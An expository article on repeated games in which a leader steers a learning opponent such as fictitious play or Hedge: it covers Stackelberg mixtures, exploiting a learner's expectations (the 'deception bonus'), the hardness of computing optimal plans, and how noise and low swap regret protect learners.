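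If hunting hare has a payoff of 3, a learner hunts stag only after seeing opponents hunt stag three times in a row. In a large population, a learner will almost never meet the rational player three times in a row, so stag hunting doesn't start to spread.

Schipper points to another of Ellison's examples, a game with three actions per player in which teaching can become more effective as the population grows. A large population therefore doesn't always remove the incentive to teach.

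## How much can the leader vary its play before the opponent deviates?

Once repeating one action has led the learner to play the target reply, the leader can mix in more profitable actions as long as the learner's incentive to deviate to any other reply stays at or below zero.

### Finding the best mixture

Vundurthy and colleagues find the best mixture with a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Write q(a) for the share of rounds in which the leader plays a, and v(a, target) for the leader's payoff from a while the learner plays the target. The program is:

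maximize the sum over all a of q(a) × v(a, target)

subject to: sum over all a of q(a) × [u(a, r) − u(a, target)] ≤ 0, for every other reply r

The shares must also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The sum in the second line is the learner's incentive to deviate to r.

With one learner, the leader solves the program once for each possible target and picks the best result. In the two-row game, let p be the share of U. If the target is B, p must stay between the two thresholds found earlier, 1/6 and 7/10, and the leader earns 10p + 15(1 − p). D gives the leader more than U does, so the leader should play U as rarely as the thresholds allow.

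| Target | Shares of U that hold it | Best share of U | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7/10 or more | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1/6 to 7/10 | 1/6 | 14.17 |
| R | 1/6 or less | 1/6 | 7.17 |

The leader earns more than twice as much by playing U one round in six as it does at the Nash equilibrium (6) or by always playing D (7).

Vundurthy and colleagues argue that the leader's best plan always ends with the learner playing a single reply, since switching between replies could only lower the leader's payoff. This is true in the two-row game, but in some games a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value by making the learner switch. In the two-row game, while the learner plays B, each D earns the leader 5/6 more than 14.17 and reduces B's lead over R by one point. Each U earns 25/6 less than 14.17 and adds five points to B's lead, so the leader gives up 5/6 for each point it adds. The leader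 therefore can't keep its average above 14.17 without using up B's lead, and the learner then moves to R, where the leader earns at most 8.

### The same payoff as announcing a mixture

The program also finds the best mixture to announce, because the Stackelberg value is defined by the same objective and constraints. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) for the result that a computer can find this value for any two-player game given as a payoff table in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size.

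In the published version of their paper, Vundurthy and colleagues cite Conitzer and Sandholm for the point that an announced strategy may be mixed, yet they still describe their own strategies as able to earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. This is true only if the announced strategy must be pure, since a leader that announced its best mixture would also earn 14.17. The paper does show that the leader needn't announce anything, because a learner that counts actions will come to expect the mixture anyway.

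The gain from using a mixture has no upper limit. If the leader's payoff of 15 in the two-row game were 1,500, the best pure announcement would still be worth 7, but the mixture would be worth about 1,252. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Value of Commitment*, study how large this gain can be in different classes of games and its average size in randomly drawn games.

### Building a lead and spending it

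The linear program gives the share of each action but not the order. Vundurthy and colleagues suggest that the leader repeat the sequence U, D, D, D, D, D in the two-row game. In their version, the learner counts the leader's current action before replying, so it plays L in the first round, when it has seen only U, and B in every later round. The leader's average approaches 14.17.

Suppose the leader repeats D, D, D, D, D, U instead. The shares over each cycle are the same, but during the five D's the share of U in the record stays below 1/6, so the learner plays R. It plays B only in the sixth round, when U brings the share up to exactly 1/6. The leader averages (5 × 7 + 10)/6 = 7.5.

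The difference comes from B's lead over R in the learner's running scores. If the leader starts with U, B gains a five-point lead, and each D then reduces it by one point. If the leader starts with D, B has no lead yet, so it falls behind R. Adding one U at the beginning would fix this, since U followed by endless repetitions of D, D, D, D, D, U is the same sequence as the first schedule.

An extra U also helps a leader that can't rely on winning ties. In the first schedule, B and R are tied at the end of every cycle. If the leader plays one more U before the first cycle, B always stays at least five points ahead of R. The learner remembers that U forever, so the leader has to play it only once, and its long-run average is still 14.17.

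### Two learners at once

In Vundurthy and colleagues' Example 2, the leader chooses A, B or C and wants to hold a row learner at U and a column learner at R. While they stay there, the leader earns 6 from A, 7 from B and 5 from C. With a, b and c for the shares of the three actions, the program is:

maximize 6a + 7b + 5c, subject to a + b + c = 1 and

- −a + 2b − c ≤ 0 (row learner to M)
- a + 3b − 2c ≤ 0 (row learner to D)
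- −a − 7b − 2c ≤ 0 (column learner to L)
- a − 6b − c ≤ 0 (column learner to N)

B is the most profitable action, but it makes both of the row learner's alternatives more attractive. Because a + c equals 1 − b, the first limit simplifies to b ≤ 1/3. The second simplifies to 3a + 5b ≤ 2, so if b is 1/3, a can be at most 1/9. The best shares are 1/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 5/9 for C, which earn the leader 52/9, or about 5.78. The leader would earn 5 if it always played C, and would end up with 3 if it used fictitious play like the others.

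With several learners, there can be many possible targets. Five learners with four replies each have 1,024 combinations. Vundurthy and colleagues therefore consider only the equilibria that the learners reach when the leader repeats one action, which gives one program per leader action. They acknowledge that this shortcut may miss the best strategy. In the two-row game, the learner's best replies to U and D are L and R, so the shortcut excludes B and yields 7.17 instead of 14.17. In Example 2, the shortcut doesn't reduce the leader's payoff, because no other pair of replies gives the leader more than U and R, whichever action the leader plays.

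The leader's mixture need not include the action that brings the learners to the target. In Example 3, the leader drops A once the learners are at the target, then repeats a cycle of one B and six C's. It earns 60/7, or about 8.57, per round, compared with at most 3.89 when everyone uses fictitious play. B strengthens the row learner's incentive to stay at the target and weakens the column learner's, while C does the reverse. With each B, the row learner's target action gains six points over its most tempting alternative, and the six C's cancel that gain. The column learner's target action loses two points with each B and regains them with the first two C's.

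### The published schedule and a bad one

In Vundurthy and colleagues' schedule for Example 2, the leader plays C nine times, then repeats the sequence C, C, C, C, C, B, B, B, A forever. The learners never switch from U and R, and the leader's average approaches 52/9.

As a warning, they describe a leader that opens with only three C's and then repeats the cycle A, B, B, B, C, C, C, C, C. The next table follows one cycle, assuming the learners start at U and R and each switches only when another reply is strictly better. After the opening C's, the row learner's score for U is 3 points higher than for M and 6 higher than for D. The column learner plays R throughout.

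| Leader plays | U's lead over M | U's lead over D | Row learner plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | U | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | U | 7 |
| B | 0 | −1 | D | 4 |
| B | −2 | −4 | D | 4 |
| C | −1 | −2 | D | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | D | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | U | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | U | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | U | 5 |

The leads end where they began, so every cycle goes the same way. The leader earns 42 points in nine rounds, or 4.67 per round, which is less than the 5 it would earn by playing only C. Vundurthy and colleagues give a lower figure, 3.67, which matches what the leader would earn if it started each cycle with no lead and won every tie.

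But the problem is the short opening rather than the order within the cycle. If the leader opens with five C's instead of three, so that it repeats C, C, C, C, C, A, B, B, B, the "bad" order never tempts either learner to deviate. This order needs no extra C's before the first cycle, while the published one needs at least one. Without that extra C, M moves a point ahead of U at the third B. Playing A before the B's prevents this because A adds a point to U's lead over M.

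### Where the proof of the schedule fails

Vundurthy and colleagues claim in Theorem 5 that a schedule of this kind works in general, but the theorem is false as stated. In their schedule, the leader first repeats the action that brings the learners to the target, for at least as many rounds as there are in one cycle. Each cycle then starts with that action, if the mixture includes it, and continues with the others in any order. The proof uses the faulty Lemma 2 to replace the limits on incentives with limits on shares.

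The following game is a counterexample. The leader picks the row, the learner picks the column, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | T | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 11 |
| **C** | 0, 5 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |

The leader wants the learner to play T, which is the best reply to C. In the linear program's solution, the leader plays each action a third of the time, for an average of 2/3. Under the theorem, the leader can play C three times and then repeat the sequence C, A, B.

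After the opening, X is 3 points behind T. Each cycle starts with C, which puts X 4 points behind, and then A puts it 1 point ahead. The learner switches to X, and the leader earns nothing from A. B puts X back to 3 points behind, so every cycle repeats this. The leader earns 1/3 per round, half the amount stated in the theorem, even though C's share never falls below a third and the shares of A and B never rise above a third.

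The leader could avoid the deviation by playing B before A, or by adding one more C at the start if the learner stays with T in a tie. With a single learner, any order works after a long enough opening of Cs. Each C increases T's lead over both alternatives, while a cycle with the planned shares can lower that lead by at most a fixed amount before restoring it to at least its level at the start of the cycle.

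The published proof works if, for every deviation, the repeated action has the lowest coefficient of all the actions in the mixture. Replacing any other action with the repeated one then lowers every incentive to deviate or leaves it unchanged. Example 2 doesn't meet this condition, so one has to check its incentives directly.

### Learners that forget

A learner that forgets old rounds gives the leader less room to vary its play than one with full memory, which never forgets the lead the leader has built up. In the two-row game, suppose the learner has already seen the current action and breaks ties in the leader's favor. If it remembers only the last three rounds, three D's in a row are enough to make it play R, so the leader has to play U every third round and earns 13.33. If it remembers ten rounds, the leader must always keep at least two U's in its memory, because one in ten is less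 than a sixth. The leader can do this by playing U every fifth round, which earns 14.

If the learner multiplies its old counts by 0.8 each round, the leader can keep it playing B by playing U every fourth round, and earn an average of 13.75. The learner's belief in U falls to 17.3 percent just before each U, and one more D would lower it to 13.9 percent. A learner that remembers only the current action never plays B, so the leader can earn at most 7.

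### A margin for less predictable learners

A fixed schedule is risky against a learner that does more than count actions. If the learner noticed the cycle of one U and five D's, it could play L whenever U was due and R otherwise, and the leader would average only 6.83. The leader can prevent this by drawing its action at random in each round.

But drawing U with a probability of exactly 1/6 works badly against fictitious play. The share of U in the record drifts above and below 1/6 by chance, so late in the game the learner is about as likely to play R as B. The leader's expected payoff is then only about 10.7. The leader does better by playing U slightly more often than the linear program's 1/6, which makes B strictly the best reply.

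Deng and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that such a margin is enough against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of its best single action in hindsight. If V is the Stackelberg value and T the number of rounds, then for any ε > 0 the leader can guarantee itself a total of at least

(V − ε)T − o(T)

where o(T) stands for a loss that grows more slowly than T, so its effect on the average disappears over time.

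The proof starts from the Stackelberg mixture, to which the target is a best reply but may be tied with others. The leader combines this with a second mixture, given weight δ, against which the target beats every alternative by at least κ > 0. The learner then loses at least δκ in expectation each time it plays something else, so a no-regret learner does so in only a vanishing share of rounds. The leader gives up an amount per round proportional to δ, which it can make as small as it likes.

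In the two-row game, the second mixture can be a 50-50 mix of U and D, since B is better than both alternatives by 2 there. With δ at 0.03, the leader plays U about 17.7 percent of the time instead of 16.7. This makes B better than R by 0.06 and lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05 per round.

The right margin depends on how quickly the learner learns. Suppose the learner's total payoff over 10,000 rounds is guaranteed to come within 100 points of what its best single reply would have earned. If the leader plays U 17 percent of the time, the learner loses only 0.02 points each time it plays R, so it could play R in as many as 5,000 rounds, and the leader can be sure of only about 10.7 points per round on average. If the leader plays U 21.5 percent of the time, the learner loses 0.29 points each time, so it can play R in at most about 345 rounds, and the leader is sure of about 13.7. With a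 million rounds and a limit of 1,000 points, playing U 18.2 percent of the time guarantees the leader about 14.

Theorem 4 assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated reply, meaning a reply that some other reply or mixture of replies always matches or beats. Without this assumption, the leader may be unable to make its target strictly best. For example, suppose the learner had a second version of B that gave it the same payoffs but gave the leader nothing. The learner could play that version forever without regret.

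To choose the right shares, the leader also has to know the learner's payoffs or discover them during play. This is easy in the two-row game. If the leader plays seven U's and then only D's, the learner leaves B at the 36th D, which shows that the limit on U's share lies between 16.3 and 16.7 percent. It can be much harder in games with many actions. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers a leader that faces fictitious play without knowing the learner's payoffs and looks for a mixture that no small change would improve by much. For some families of games, any method needs at least e^(C/ε) rounds on average, where ε is the allowed error and C is a positive constant. Halving the allowed error therefore squares this minimum.

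## Can the leader earn more by building up an expectation and then breaking it?

In some games, a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value by getting the learner to expect one action and then playing another. The gain depends on the game, and sometimes on whether the learner sees the leader's current action before replying.

### Winning every round of matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Suppose the learner wins a point from the leader if the coins match and loses one to the leader if they differ. A leader that must announce its strategy can do no better than toss a fair coin, which earns it 0 on average.

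Now suppose the learner uses fictitious play with no starting counts and picks heads whenever its scores are tied. The leader alternates between tails and heads.

| Round | Scores of heads and tails | Learner plays | Leader plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | −1 and 1 | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 4 | −1 and 1 | tails | heads | 1 |

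The leader wins every round. The learner could have broken even by always showing heads, so fictitious play is not a no-regret rule.

The exploit doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. If the learner picks at random when tied, the leader breaks even on average in the odd rounds and still wins all the even ones, for an average of 0.5 per round. If the learner has a starting count of 0.5 for heads, ties never occur and the leader wins every round again.

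The leader gains much less from a learner that adapts gradually. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, plays each reply with a probability proportional to exp(η × its score), where η is a step size that is usually small in long games. Against Hedge, the same alternation earns 0 in odd rounds and tanh(η) in even rounds. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, mention √(8 ln 2 / T) as a common choice of η for a game of T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, so the leader averages about 0.012 per round.

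Guo and Mu study zero-sum games with two actions per player in which neither player has a dominant action. They prove that the leader's best sequence of actions against Hedge repeats with a fixed period, except in a few rounds at the end. The period depends on how much the learner's two replies differ in payoff against each of the leader's actions. If these differences are 2 and 3 points, the sequence repeats every five rounds.

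### When the learner sees the current action first

Ahmadi and colleagues add a safe reply, C, to matching pennies. It pays the learner a tiny amount, ε/T, and the leader nothing:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, ε/T |
| **B** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, ε/T |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader favors A or B by more than a tiny margin, the learner matches that action and the leader loses on average. Otherwise the learner plays C.

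Suppose the leader plays B, A, B, A and so on, and the learner counts only past rounds. The learner starts with A, because all scores are tied and A comes first. It then plays B, C, B, C and so on. The leader earns 1 in the first round and in every even round, so its average approaches 0.5.

If the learner counts the current action before replying, the leader loses an average of 0.5 points per round with the same sequence. When the leader plays B, B has the highest score, so the learner plays B and the leader loses 1. When the leader then plays A, the scores of A and B are level again and C is slightly ahead, so the learner plays C and the leader earns 0.

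No other sequence would earn the leader a positive total either. A learner that sees the current action first earns at least as much in total as its highest score. In each round, its total rises by the same amount as the score of the reply it plays, and that reply now has the highest score. So if the total was at least as high as every score before the round, it still is afterwards. The score of C reaches ε by the end, so the learner earns at least ε. The leader loses whatever the learner gains, except for the tiny payoffs from C, which add up to at most ε, so the leader's total is at most 0.

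The same argument applies to every zero-sum game. If the learner has no starting counts and sees the current action first, the leader can't average more than the value of the game.

### Half a game of one action, then a switch

The gains so far come from surprising the learner one round at a time. In the game that Deng and colleagues use to beat the Stackelberg value, the leader builds up an expectation for half the game and then profits for most of the other half:

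| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, s | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Here s is a small positive number. The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, which gives it 2. If it announces Bottom with a probability above one half, the learner plays Mid and the leader loses 2. If the probability is one half or less, the leader gets at most 0 against Right, because Top loses as much against Right as Bottom wins. The leader always gets 0 against Left, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

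Suppose s is 0.1, the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner uses fictitious play and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost reply. The leader plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Scores of Left, Mid and Right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–551 | Bottom | Left | −1, −449, 0 | 0 |
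| 552–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 898 |

In the second half, the learner's best reply is Mid, but Mid starts 500 points behind and gains only one point per round. Left quickly loses its small lead, and Right then stays ahead until the last round.

The leader gains by playing all its Tops first, while the learner is playing Left. The learner plays Right only while Bottom makes up no more than half of the record, so the leader needs at least one Top for every Bottom. If the leader mixed the two, it would lose 2 for each Top it played against Right.

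Seeing the current action first doesn't help the learner in this game. If the learner saw it first and broke ties in the leader's favor, the leader would earn 902 instead of 898.

In a long game, the leader's average is about 1 − s. Deng and colleagues make s smaller as the game gets longer, so the average approaches 1. Their Theorem 8 covers every mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays a reply whose score is well behind another's. The leader can use the same plan against all such learners, including Hedge.

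A no-regret guarantee doesn't prevent this. The learner finishes with −1 points, and its best single reply in hindsight would have earned 0, so its regret after 1,000 rounds is one point. But it could have gained 449 points by playing Mid each time it played Right, which is the kind of mistake that swap regret measures.

### Does the best plan keep the learner on one reply?

Theorem 1 in Vundurthy and colleagues' paper is the claim, mentioned earlier, that under the leader's best plan the learner "plays a single action in the steady state".

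The proof assigns a single value to the leader for each of the learner's replies, but that value depends on what the leader plays at the same time. When the learner plays Right, the leader gets 2 from Bottom and −2 from Top. The rounds of Top that lead the learner to switch to Right can come earlier, while the learner is still playing another action.

Whether the switching game contradicts the theorem depends on the meaning of "steady state", which the paper doesn't define. If it means the long run of an endless game, the example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the leader can't profitably repeat the plan. After round 1,000, Left is 450 points behind and gains 0.1 with each Top. To bring the learner back to Left, the leader would have to play Top 4,500 times and lose 2 points each time, giving up 9,000 points to repeat a plan that earned 898. For any s below 1, the leader loses more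 than it gains by moving the learner away from Left and back again.

Theorem 2 of Vundurthy and colleagues relies on the steady-state condition, but even with that condition it fails in a game of known length. According to the theorem, the leader's highest payoff comes from the best mixture that keeps the learner at one reply. That payoff is 0 here, but the leader can earn about 0.9.

Theorem 1 also fails in endless games, and Shapley's game is a counterexample. The learner earns 1 by matching the leader's number, and the leader earns 1 by playing one number higher than the learner. If the leader announces a mixture, the learner picks the most likely number. The leader then earns 1 only by playing the next number up, which can't be more likely than the learner's pick, so the Stackelberg value is 1/2.

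Suppose the learner counts the current action, as in Vundurthy and colleagues' version, and keeps its current reply when tied. After opening with 1, 2, 2, the leader plays each number three times in a row:

| Leader plays | Counts of 1, 2 and 3 | Learner plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
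| 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each cycle adds 3 to every count, so the same pattern repeats forever. The leader averages 2/3, which is more than it could earn from any plan that keeps the learner at one number. If the learner instead chose the lowest number when tied, the leader would need longer runs. With every run ten times as long, it would average about 0.66.

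### One pass or a cycle

Deng and colleagues treat finding the best plan against a mean-based learner as a steering problem. The differences between the learner's scores for its replies define a point in space. Each reply has a region where its score is highest, and each action by the leader moves the point in a fixed direction. Merging two stretches of play within the same region does not change the leader's payoff, so only the crossings between regions matter.

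They conjecture that the best plan always takes one of two forms. If the learner has N replies, the leader either makes a single pass through at most N regions or repeats a path of at most N steps. The path may end where it started, or it may end farther out in the same direction, which makes each cycle longer than the last. The plan for the switching game is a single pass, and the plan for Shapley's game is a cycle.

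*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) studies an economic setting in which the leader builds up an expectation and breaks it once. A principal pays an agent for results, and the agent learns which level of effort pays best. Under a "free-fall" contract, the principal pays the agent a share of the results for a while and then nothing. The agent keeps working for some time because effort has paid off so far, then gradually reduces its effort. A free-fall contract is the principal's best plan against a mean-based agent if each project either succeeds or fails, or if the principal only offers fixed shares of the results.

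Both the leader and the agent can do better when the agent is a mean-based learner than when it has no swap regret. In auctions, however, a seller can leave a mean-based buyer with no net gain.

A single pass also requires the leader to know when the game will end. If the 1,000-round switching game stopped after 600 rounds, the leader would have earned only 98 points. If it ran past 1,000 rounds and the leader kept playing Bottom, the learner would move to Mid and the leader would lose 2 points per round. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* was the first work to study a leader who doesn't know how long the game will last.

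### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues use "deception" to mean shaping the learner's expectations over time and then taking advantage of them. Their example is a pool shark, who plays badly until an opponent agrees to play for money. They call a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy non-deceptive, even though it hides the leader's next action.

The deception bonus is the leader's total payoff from its best sequence of actions, minus T times the Stackelberg value. In the matching pennies example, it is T points, since the leader wins every round of a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. In the 1,000-round switching game, it is at least 898.

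The bonus is zero if the learner has a dominant reply, meaning one that is best for it whatever the leader does. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the leader would earn 10 if the learner played its second reply, but the learner always earns more from its first, so no record of past actions can make it switch.

The bonus can also be arbitrarily large. In the matching pennies game with the safe reply C, suppose the leader also has an action C. If both play C, the leader gains a large amount B and the learner loses B. If only the leader plays C, both get zero. The leader plays actions B and then A, which puts the learner's C slightly ahead, and then plays C while the learner does too. The learner never plays C again, and the leader wins a point in each of the remaining T − 3 rounds by playing its best action against the learner's next reply. The leader's total payoff is T − 1 plus the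 amount B.

If the leader announced its strategy, it could include C only with a tiny probability, because otherwise the learner would avoid its own C. The leader's total payoff from such a strategy stays close to ε over the whole game, however large B is. The bonus is unbounded only because B is. If payoffs are bounded, the leader can gain at most a fixed amount per round. The trap also relies on the learner committing itself before it sees the leader's C.

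A plan that sacrifices immediate payoff doesn't always earn much of a deception bonus. In another game from Ahmadi and colleagues, the leader's first action always yields 0, and its second yields 1 or a large amount, depending on the opponent's reply. If the leader always takes the better immediate payoff, it earns 1 per round. If it alternates between the actions, it earns the large amount every other round. But it would earn almost as much by announcing a nearly even mixture of the two, so the bonus is tiny.

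### Finding the best sequence

In 2010, Munoz de Cote and Jennings treated finding the best sequence of actions against fictitious play as a planning problem. Earlier work had dealt only with learners with limited memory.

Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem exactly for any count-based learner. They use dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. The learner's next reply depends only on the counts, so the program needs to keep only the best way of reaching each set of counts. Write V(c) for the leader's highest total after playing its actions the number of times listed in c. Then

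V(c) = maximum over actions a of [V(c with one fewer a) + the leader's payoff from a against the learner's reply to those earlier counts]

The maximum covers every action that could have come last. The program works through the counts from one round up to T. The leader's best total is the highest V among the counts that add up to T.

The running time is at most proportional to k²nT^k, where k is the number of leader actions, n is the number of learner actions, and T is the number of rounds. In a 1,000-round game, a leader with two actions has about 500,000 possible sets of action counts, compared with 2^1,000 possible sequences. With three actions there are about 168 million sets, and with ten there are about 3 × 10²³, which is too many to work through.

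If the learner remembers only the last m rounds, the program tracks those m actions instead, and its running time is proportional to at most k^(m+2)nT. This is practical when m is small. For larger m, Ahmadi and colleagues divide the game into blocks of m rounds. The leader uses one block to fill the learner's memory and the next to profit from it. If all payoffs are at least 0, this earns at least half of the best possible total, because either the odd blocks or the even blocks must account for at least half of that total.

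A short repeating cycle isn't always enough for the leader, even if the learner has full memory and the game is small. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the leader earns something only when certain scores cancel exactly, and the payoffs are prime numbers chosen to make that rare. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the leader needs at least 12,901 rounds to earn anything.

### How large is the bonus in random games?

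To measure the typical bonus, Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games with payoffs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and averaged 500 games for each setting. In one set of experiments they varied the number of actions in 25-round games, and in the other they varied the number of rounds with three actions per player.

The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the two players' payoffs were drawn separately. It rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games but stayed low in the others. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

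Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that deception helps the leader in competitive settings but offers little when both players can benefit from the same outcome. A larger random game is more likely to contain a good action against each of the learner's predictable replies, but it is also likely to contain more outcomes that suit both players.

The timing of the learner's replies probably explains much of the difference. Their learner counts only past rounds, so the leader knows its reply in advance. If the learner saw the current action before replying, the bonus in zero-sum games would disappear, by the argument above. The large bonuses therefore measure how much a leader gains by anticipating a fully predictable opponent. The low averages in the other games suggest that opportunities like the one in the switching game are uncommon or small when payoffs are random, at least in games this short.

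### How hard is it to compute the best plan?

The dynamic program becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. Four papers since 2024 show that no efficient (polynomial-time) method exists in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it.

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) turns the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle into a repeated game against an opponent that uses fictitious play. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. The leader can earn a point in every round if the network has such a cycle, and otherwise must miss at least one point. An efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the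 leader's best total would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

This leaves a lot of room for good approximations, because the two cases differ by only one point over the whole game. The game also has only about half as many rounds as actions, and the learner can change its reply in every round, whereas most no-regret learners change more slowly.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a much stronger result for Hedge. For some constant c > 0, no efficient method can always come within cT points of the best sequence, so the leader's shortfall per round doesn't shrink in longer games. This holds even if the number of actions is as small a power of T as T^0.01 and the learner's step size is as small as 1/T^0.99.

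The proof uses a version of the traveling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. Earlier work showed that it is hard even to find a tour within about 0.2 percent of the shortest. This fixed margin produces a loss in every round rather than a single lost point.

Ahmadi and colleagues returned to fictitious play in July 2026 and proved that the leader's problem is hard even in zero-sum games. No efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the leader's best total, or come within T^α points of it for any α below 1. In their construction, the leader's actions set a list of variables to true or false. The leader collects a very large payoff when the learner plays a reply called Done, which the learner does only if the settings satisfy a list of conditions. Deciding whether any settings satisfy those conditions is a standard hard problem.

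That payoff must be larger than everything else the leader could earn in the whole game, so it grows with the number of rounds, T. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that grow more slowly than T.

The most general result came in October 2026. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, proves that the loss of cT applies to a broad class of mean-based learners, with payoffs between −1 and 1. The loss holds even if the leader can use a mixed action in each round and is compared only with the best sequence of pure actions. Mixing makes the Stackelberg value easy to compute in one-shot games, but it doesn't help here.

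Fictitious play meets the condition because it never plays a reply when another has a higher score. The result therefore also answers the question left open in 2024 of whether an efficient method could match the best plan against fictitious play, up to a loss per round that shrinks to zero.

The construction combines many small cases of building up an expectation and breaking it. The leader chooses points in a network. It first "activates" a point, which puts one of the learner's replies in the lead, and then "harvests" it by playing an action that gives the leader a payoff while using up that lead. If it activates two connected points, another reply moves ahead and blocks the payoff. So although each build-up is simple by itself, the leader needs a large set of points with no connections between them, and finding one is hard.

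All four results describe the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game. A leader with two or three actions can still use the dynamic program.

The problem also becomes much easier in zero-sum games if the learner uses a no-regret algorithm. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the leader can play its best action against the learner's current mixture in every round. This always earns at least the value of the game, and no plan can beat that value by more than the learner's regret, so the leader's shortfall per round against the best plan vanishes in long games. Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result doesn't contradict this, because fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm.

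## What protects a learner from being steered?

A learner could be protected in two ways. The first is to prevent the leader from choosing where play ends up. The second is only to prevent the leader from exploiting the learning rule to earn more than the Stackelberg value, which the leader could get by announcing its strategy openly. Several known rules provide the second protection. The first is harder to achieve, because the leader can steer any learner that replies well to what the leader does.

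### Noise in the reply

Fictitious play fails even at the second aim, because a leader can beat it in every round of matching pennies. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that every deterministic rule has this weakness. An opponent who can predict the learner's reply can always make it the wrong one, so the learner earns nothing, even though some fixed reply would have won at least half the rounds.

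Randomness protects a learner from being steered. In a method called Perturbed Follow the Leader, the learner adds a random bonus to each reply's score and plays the reply with the highest total. If its payoffs lie between 0 and h, it draws each bonus by flipping a coin that lands heads with a small probability ε, counting the tails before the first heads, and multiplying that count by h.

The proof compares this learner with an imaginary one that has the same bonuses but sees the leader's current action before replying. Without bonuses, the imaginary learner would earn at least as much as the best single reply, by the argument given earlier for learners that see the current action. The bonuses can cost it no more than the largest bonus, which averages at most (h/ε)(1 + ln n) for n replies. The real learner's scores lack only the latest round, which can change the difference between two scores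 by at most h. With probability at least 1 − ε, the top reply leads by more than that, and both learners choose it. The real learner's expected total is therefore at least

(1 − ε) × (total of the best single reply) − (h/ε)(1 + ln n)

If the learner sets ε to √((1 + ln n)/T) in a game of T rounds, its regret is at most 2h√((1 + ln n)/T) per round. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, this limit is about 0.05 points per round, whereas fictitious play can lose a whole point per round. The learner must draw new bonuses every round if the leader reacts to its play.

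The drawback is slower learning. In this example the bonuses average about 150 points. If the leader always shows heads, fictitious play makes at most one mistake, but the noisy learner makes about 38.

If the bonuses come from a Gumbel distribution instead, the rule becomes Hedge, which applies the logit formula to total scores. The smooth best reply described earlier applies the formula to average payoffs with a fixed β, so some regret always remains, though in the long run it is at most ln(n)/β per round. For the regret to vanish, β has to grow during the game, for example in proportion to √t.

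Fictitious play without noise can also have low regret if it rarely switches replies. *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes* (Monderer, Samet and Sela, 1997) proves that a fictitious-play learner always expects to earn at least its past average payoff. Without starting counts, its regret per round is exactly the difference between its expected payoff and that average. The proof also implies that total regret is at most the number of switches times the largest difference between two replies' payoffs against the same action. But the leader largely controls how often the learner switches.

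In zero-sum games, low regret is enough to achieve the second aim, because the leader can win only what the learner loses. In other games it may not be enough, as in the switching game.

### Why low swap regret caps the leader

A learner whose swap regret per round vanishes has stronger protection. Deng and colleagues prove (Theorem 6) that the leader can then earn at most the Stackelberg value V per round, plus an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer.

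1. Group the rounds by the learner's reply. For each reply b, calculate how often the leader played each of its actions in those rounds. These shares form a mixture.
2. Reply b must be a best reply to that mixture, or very nearly. Otherwise the learner could have gained by replacing b with another reply throughout the group, and it would have swap regret.
3. If b is a best reply, the leader's average in the group is what it would earn by announcing the mixture and having the learner reply with b. By definition, that is at most V.
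4. This holds for every group, so the leader's overall average is at most V too.

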